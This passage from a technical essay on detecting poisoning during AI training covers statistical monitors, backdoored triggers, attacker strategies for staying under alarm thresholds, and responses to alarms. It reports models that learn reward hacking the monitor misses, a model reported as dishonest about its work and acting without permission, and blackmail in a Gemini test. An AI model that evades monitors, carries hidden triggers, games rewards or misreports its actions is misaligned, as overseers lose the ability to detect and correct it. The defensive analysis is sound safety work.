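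CUSUM is worse at detecting a shift near the end of training because it has few checkpoints after the shift to add up. Using a larger panel for the finished model helps.

Slow drift can also continue from one model to the next. If the team compares B only with its share at the start of each run, B could gain just under 1.9 points in each of five runs, more than 9 points in total, without an alarm. The team should keep the first model's counts as a second baseline, and keep the model itself so that it can repeat the counts whenever the prompts or the software change.

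Counting more outputs reduces what an attacker can hide. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes a similar result for messages hidden in noise, called the square-root law: the longest message that a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. Suppose the team counted imports in all million scripts, the scripts were independent and the team knew B's normal share exactly. An alarm at 4.9 standard errors would then go off at

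$$4.9 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 686$$

extra scripts, and four million scripts would hide only twice as many. In practice, users' requests change from week to week, so nobody knows the normal share that precisely.

### Shifts spread over many features

An attacker might also move many features slightly and none of them far. Suppose 100 independent features each move by one standard error. The limit for a single feature is 4.9 standard errors, so all 100 will almost certainly pass. A pooled test adds up the squares of the measured changes, where $z_i$ is the change in feature $i$ in standard errors:

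$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{100} z_i^2$$

If nothing has changed, each square averages 1, so $Q$ averages 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 100} \approx 14$. The shifts raise the average of each square to 2 and the average of $Q$ to 200, which is about 7 standard deviations above normal.

The result depends on which features go into the sum. Over all 10,000 cells, the sum has a standard deviation of 141, so the same 100 shifts raise it by only 0.7 standard deviations. Calculating one sum for each environment and one for each supplier works better. In an environment with 200 features, the shifts would raise the sum by 5 standard deviations. If all 100 features are packages from one owner and all of them rise, adding the changes without squaring them increases this to 10 standard deviations.

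Real features are correlated, since a program that imports one library often imports others commonly used with it. If every pair of the 100 features had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of $Q$ would be about 45, and the same shifts would raise $Q$ by only 2.2 standard deviations. Ordinary learning also moves many features at once, so $Q$ will be high in almost every healthy run. The team therefore has to set the threshold from reference runs. Even then, an alarm from a pooled test doesn't identify the features that caused it.

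Tests based on sums of squares work best when many features move. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) proved this for a related regression problem. Under certain conditions, such a test is essentially optimal when the number of affected variables is at least about the square root of the total (100 for 10,000 cells), but not when fewer are affected.

A method called higher criticism is useful when a few dozen cells move and none of them moves far enough to stand out alone. It checks whether there are too many small p-values. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapted it to pairs of tables such as the word counts of two collections of text. Import counts from two checkpoints have the same form. With $N$ p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

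$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1 \le i \le \gamma N} \sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1 - p_{(i)})}}$$

where $\gamma$ is often 0.05 or 0.1. Among 10,000 p-values, chance alone should put about ten below 0.001. If the 30th smallest is 0.001, its score is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times \frac{0.003 - 0.001}{\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}} \approx 6.3$$

so the excess is 6.3 times its usual chance variation. The method takes the highest such score over all the cut-offs. The p-values don't have to come from a normal distribution, as *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* points out, which is convenient for rare imports.

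For features with high counts, Donoho and Kipnis proved that higher criticism can detect weaker shifts than a test of the smallest p-value when the number of affected features is between about $N^{1/4}$ and $N^{1/2}$, where $N$ is the total number of features. If $N$ is 10,000, that range is about 10 to 100. When fewer than about 10 features are affected, the two tests have the same detection limit.

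These proofs apply as $N$ grows without bound, and the gain at $N = 10{,}000$ is modest. Suppose 40 independent cells each move by 2.5 standard errors. At a 1% risk of a false alarm, the single-cell limit and the sum of squares would each catch this about 29% of the time. Raising an alarm when at least five p-values fall below 0.0001 would catch it about 43% of the time, with a lower risk of a false alarm. Higher criticism loses part of that gain because it searches many cut-offs, but the team doesn't have to guess the right one in advance.

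### Unrecorded features and expected learning

No pooled test can detect a change in a feature that is missing from the log, so it helps to keep part of the list secret. Suppose an attack noticeably moves five features and the team watches a random 30% of the candidates. The chance that it is watching at least one of the five is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models detection as a game in which the attacker gains from an attack but is penalized if the defender detects it, while the defender weighs the damage against false alarms. It shows that the defender must choose the detection rule at random. The attacker may know the possible rules and their probabilities, as long as the actual choice stays secret.

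Every rule worth considering flags behaviour that benefits the attacker by more than some amount. For a training monitor, this suggests setting stricter thresholds for the features that could do the most harm. Giving the 100 most harmful cells half of the 1% false-alarm risk lowers their limit from 1.9 points to 1.6 and raises the limit for the other 9,900 only slightly, to just under 2 points.

Secrecy does little against an insider who can look up the choice. It also makes the monitor harder for outsiders to audit and prevents the team from publishing counts that others could use as a reference. If the team changes the panel's prompts, it can compare results task by task only for the prompts that stay the same. Replacing a fifth of the panel at a time would preserve most of these comparisons.

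Some poisoning may look just like expected learning, because an attacker can pick a feature that clean training would raise anyway. Suppose use of library C rises from 20% to 30% on average in clean runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If the alarm is set at 40%, a poisoned run could end at 38% without triggering it.

The team can reduce this risk by checking the within-task reward gap among correct programs routinely, not only after an alarm, because a gap is suspicious even when C's curve looks normal. The main drawback is that this requires an independent check of correctness in every environment, so it may be practical only for the most harmful features.

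### Behaviour on rare inputs

A fixed panel covers only the prompts in it. If a behaviour appears on one input in 10,000, a panel of 500 random tasks has about a 5% chance of including such an input. The team would need about 30,000 tasks to raise the chance to 95%.

Prompts from real use make the sample more relevant. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a candidate model write a new one. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this largely turns coverage into the smaller problems of simulating enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to find the misbehaviour. Auditing is the easier of the two when the monitored feature is imports.

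This approach requires access to users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns, and teams that have no users yet can't use it. Public collections are a substitute, but OpenAI warns that they may not reveal the same failures as current traffic. In one such collection, WildChat, people chose to share their conversations, so sensitive uses may be underrepresented. The way people use AI has also changed since those conversations were collected.

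Realistic prompts don't reveal a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger ordinary users never type. Guo and colleagues implanted such a behaviour with about 200 poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size, and with almost no effect on ordinary metrics such as reward, entropy and benchmark scores.

The training log is more likely to reveal such a behaviour than the panel. Guo and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data, so their poisoned prompts produced about 8,000 rollouts. The harmful behaviour became more common in these rollouts as training went on, but they were about 2% of the total, which explains why the overall curves looked normal. Grouping rollouts by similar prompts before counting would make the poisoned ones easier to find. Guo and colleagues also concede that their triggers are long, which makes them more vulnerable to a targeted search.

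The log of the current run won't help if the behaviour came from an earlier stage of training. In *Malice in Agentland*, a model that had already learned a triggered behaviour from poisoned examples went through three passes of GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success on the tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the reward provided no signal against the behaviour.

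Earlier attacks changed output length both with and without triggers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reversed 5% of the human choices between two answers that were used to train a reward model. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, while the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. Any chart of length would have shown that increase. Another version targeted questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions but to only 54% of other prompts, so a panel with few "How" questions could have missed most of the effect. *BadReasoner* (2025) used a trigger to control how much unnecessary reasoning a model writes.

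Capping each supplier's share of training works much better against a broad preference than against a triggered behaviour. Suppose an environment with a 10% share would raise B from 2% to 50%. Under the simple update rule, cutting its share to 2% would cut the total push to a fifth, and B would reach only about 4%. The cap also means the team gets less use out of good environments from honest suppliers.

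An attacker may need only a fixed number of examples to train a triggered behaviour into a model, regardless of their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned pretraining documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. In a run with 20,000 tasks, a cap of 1% would still allow 200 tasks, as many as Guo and colleagues needed.

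### Planting harmless shifts

A team can test its monitor by creating harmless shifts and counting how many the monitor detects. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional threats into X-rays of real bags.

The easiest way to test the monitor is to edit a copy of the output log so that the share of programs containing B rises by 2 percentage points. This tests the counting and the statistics but not the training. A fuller test is to reward something harmless, such as a particular variable name, in a branch of the run that the team later discards. This takes extra computing power but also shows whether the panel's prompts bring out the change. In either test, the people who run the monitor shouldn't know what to look for.

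The team needs a fair number of these tests. If the monitor catches 16 of 20 planted shifts, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%.

Planted shifts must also be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had airport screeners rate a sample of planted images. The screeners saw artifacts in 24% of them, unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and at least one of these problems in 34%. An unusually abrupt planted shift would likewise make a monitor look better than it is. Even realistic planted shifts measure the detection rate only for shifts the team has thought of, and an attacker may think of others.

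### Does monitoring only move the attack elsewhere?

An attacker who knows the monitor could use one of its blind spots. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) gives an example from a simulated system of water tanks, where an attack stays below the alarm threshold but still causes a significant loss of performance.

Urbina and colleagues got more encouraging results at a real water treatment testbed. When the monitor judged each reading separately, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water from a tank unless the operators accepted very frequent false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented any spill.

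In another part of the plant, monitoring only slowed the attacker down. The attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic when the monitor used the best model of the process, and less than three when it used the weakest, but no model prevented it indefinitely. A delay may be more useful in AI training, because a run ends after a limited number of steps. That advantage disappears if the team resets its baseline for every new model.

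How much the monitor helps therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants B in as many programs as possible has to broadly shift a feature that is easy to count. Without monitoring, B could rise from 2% to 95% of scripts, or 930,000 extra scripts in every million. Limiting the increase to 19,000 scripts per million cuts that by 98%, and even a limit of 100,000 cuts it by 89%.

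An attacker who wants to compromise one particular company may need only a single script. A triggered behaviour suits that goal much better than a broad preference for B, and the panel will probably miss it. But the attacker then has to get the trigger into that company's prompts, which a broad preference doesn't require.

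## What should be done when an alarm fires?

A team has to respond to an alarm before it knows the cause. In the two-library example, it can keep training and watch library B, or intervene in several ways. In the table, "cause" means whatever in training favours B, and "habit" means the preference for B that the model has already learned.

| Response | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
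| Keep training and watch | B may spread further | The cause and the habit |
| Suspend one environment | Its tasks, while the checks last | The habit |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All training since then | The cause, unless someone fixes it |
| Change the reward | Possible side effects on other features | Often the habit |
| Filter the data | Good examples go too | Often the habit |
| Add an instruction at deployment | Very little | The cause and the habit |

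A response that costs $C$ and prevents a harm of size $H$ is worthwhile when the probability of poisoning exceeds $C/H$, so less expensive responses need less evidence. Suppose a poisoned model would cost the company 100 times as much as suspending an environment and five times as much as returning to an earlier checkpoint. The threshold is then 1% for suspending the environment and 20% for returning to the checkpoint. In the earlier invented example, the probability of poisoning was 2.6% after the alarm and about 33% after a follow-up test. The alarm alone would therefore justify suspending the environment, and the test would justify returning to the earlier checkpoint. The possibility of an accidental fault strengthens the case for both responses, because a broken environment needs repair even if nobody broke it deliberately.

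### An order of action for library B

Suppose the alarm fires when B has risen from 50% to 60% in the table environment. The alarm alone is enough reason to save the current checkpoint, the rollouts and a copy of the environment before the vendor updates anything. The team should then rerun the prompt panel on the starting and current checkpoints, using the same software for both. If the gap disappears, the alarm was a fluke or a measurement fault.

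If the rise persists and is concentrated in the table environment, the team should suspend that environment and continue training on the other 49. This removes 2% of the training tasks if all environments have equal shares. It stops the push towards B but doesn't reverse the rise, so B will probably stay near 60%.

The team can then test the cause by comparing rewards within tasks and swapping one library for the other. If programs with A time out in the environment but pass with the official release of A, that justifies replacing the slow copy and returning the environment to training. The two libraries will then pass equally often, which again leaves B near 60%.

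Whether to undo the rise depends on what B is. If B is a popular, well-maintained library, ten extra points do little harm and the team can continue training. If B is an obscure package with one maintainer, it makes more sense to return to a checkpoint from before the rise. The team would then have to repeat the training since that checkpoint, which is 13% of a 100-checkpoint run if the rise began 13 checkpoints ago.

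Evidence of tampering, such as a copy of A that matches no official release, calls for a much broader response. The monitor detects only the features it counts, and the same attacker may have planted a triggered behaviour that the panel would miss. The team should suspend everything from that supplier and return to a checkpoint from before the supplier's first environment entered training. They should also check any other model that learned from this one's outputs.

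If the tests find no cause, chance is a reasonable explanation, because the random seed alone can shift a preference substantially. The team can then resume the environment and keep B on its short list.

Problems found after training can force a developer to cancel a release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped a model planned for October. The model had become less lazy, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If such changes appear during training, a developer may be able to go back a few checkpoints and still release the model.

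### How OpenAI dealt with the goblins

OpenAI took four steps to reduce mentions of goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality, which reduced the mentions at once but didn't change the model's weights. It removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered training data that contained them. Those two steps could only help later training, and GPT-5.5 was already being trained. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex's standing prompt.

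Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* quotes the instruction, which appears in the prompt more than once. It bans mention of goblins, five other named creatures and all "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. This ban is much broader than the habit. It probably does little harm in a coding agent, but a similar ban in a general chatbot would do more. The habit also remains in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines for users who want the creatures back.

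Telling a model to avoid certain words also has limited effect and may backfire, according to *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025). Blocking words outright can do more damage. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning the word by blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that piece. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method cut a writing-quality score to 28 out of 100. The paper's own sampler backs up and tries again only after the whole phrase appears, which preserved quality but slowed generation by 69–96%. Fine-tuning a model to avoid the phrases removed roughly 90% of them with almost no loss of quality. All of these methods need a list of what to suppress, so they can't fix a habit nobody has noticed.

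A quick follow-up would probably have helped OpenAI more than an earlier alarm. Earlier detection might have made the last-minute instruction and some of the data cleaning unnecessary. But OpenAI already had a count in November, months before it made the comparison that exposed the faulty reward. Running that comparison straight away might have let OpenAI remove the reward before it affected later models.

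This is easy to say in hindsight. Many rare words must have become more common after the launch of GPT-5.1, and most were presumably harmless. That is a good reason to automate the reward comparison, so that a small alarm gets a quick check even when nobody thinks it deserves an investigation.

### Penalising the feature

A more direct response is to make the unwanted feature cost something. Soubki and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy, though they haven't tested it. The new reward is

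$$r_{\text{new}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\, s(x,a)$$

where $s(x,a)$ is the feature's score, here 1 if the program imports B and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

It is hard to choose $\lambda$ under GRPO because the same penalty can be too weak in a broken environment and too strong in a healthy one. The group from the timeout attack has four passing B programs, two passing A programs and two that time out. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average advantage of B in this group falls only from +0.58 to +0.49, so B keeps spreading. In a healthy environment where all eight programs pass and the libraries split evenly, B programs earn 0.9 and A programs 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1, which drives B out.

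A larger penalty can hide the fault. Suppose the broken environment also offers libraries C and D, which never time out, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. A passing B program now earns 0.4, an A program earns 0.5 on average, and a C or D program earns 1. The model moves to C and D, B's count falls and the alarm stops, although A is still slow. B's count was useful because no reward was meant to control it, so once a penalty controls it, a low count is no longer evidence that the environment is healthy. If B's owner also publishes a package that the team doesn't count, the model may even switch to that package.

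A penalty of this form has changed behaviour it didn't target in a real model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither problem. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success.

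Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the effect may be more direct, because a model that has to be brief has less room to express doubt. Either way, the team needs to measure other features after adding a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere. To distinguish them, the team needs outputs from models trained with and without the correction, and even then a clean result applies only to the features it measured.

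Evidence on training against monitors supports the same conclusion. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised outputs that a monitor flagged as cheating. The monitor was either another language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat in ways the monitor was bad at detecting.

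In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges that played no part in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second monitor out of training is therefore only a partial safeguard if it resembles the first. A monitor that made random mistakes did at least as well as the real ones, even at 70% accuracy, because its errors had no pattern for the model to learn. By contrast, a script that counts imports makes very predictable mistakes, such as missing a package whose name the program assembles while it runs.

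Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged rollouts from training without penalising them. When the probe did the flagging, this kept the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but the model still found kinds of cheating that the probe had never recognised. When the judge did the flagging, dropping rollouts brought no benefit. Light penalties left the cheating in place, and under the heaviest setting 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Lower alarm thresholds, easier problems and a stronger judge helped a good deal in two other environments, but Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

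In these experiments cheating earned a high reward, so the model had a lot to gain by evading the monitor. B earns a high reward only while A is slow. Once the team has repaired the environment, the model gains nothing from B and has little incentive to hide it. A penalty is therefore much safer after the repair than before it. If returning to an earlier checkpoint is too expensive, the team could repair the environment, penalise B briefly, and stop when B returns to its starting share on the panel. Meanwhile it should keep at least one different kind of measurement out of the reward, such as the sandbox's log of the modules each program loads.

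### Once other models have learned from the outputs

Repairing an environment doesn't remove outputs that have already become training examples for another model. Training on those examples may matter more than reinforcement learning for some habits. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though the post doesn't extend this to other model families.

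The obvious remedy, deleting the examples that show the habit, often works less well than hoped. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, explains why. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and sometimes resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

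The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data. They kept the prompts the same and changed the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers or answers from Kimi or GLM. The distress hardly depended on the teacher, but fell when the prompts changed.

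They then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Dropping the prompts instead had almost no effect.

The researchers don't know exactly why, but milder versions of the behaviour in the remaining answers may still teach it to the model. Unlike deleting a prompt, replacing its answer gives the model an example of another way to behave. The blackmail result needs some caution, since Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to think of it. But the date result alone is a good reason to doubt a plain filter. OpenAI's filter could have a similar weakness, because answers without creature words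 may still carry the playful style that produced them. *Where the goblins came from* gives no count for a model trained entirely after the repair.

A filter can also miss a habit that isn't visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with paraphrases written by a teacher that had a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. Most evidence for this effect comes from cases where the teacher and student are the same model, but this is also the case when a developer retrains a model on its own outputs. Tracing the responsible examples may not help either, since *Can Data Attribution Filter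 Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that data attribution does not reliably filter out the effect.

For library B, the team should therefore replace examples where it can, by keeping the table-handling prompts and having a checkpoint from before the rise write new answers. Filtering may work better here than it did for blackmail, because deleting only the programs that import B leaves programs that use A for similar tasks. But if nearly all the programs import B, few examples that use A will remain.

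An unrelated model could write the replacements instead, but it would have its own habits. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the student's scores tended to move toward its teacher's. The team should run the prompt panel on any new teacher before using it, and record which model wrote each example so that it can find all of that model's examples if another alarm fires.
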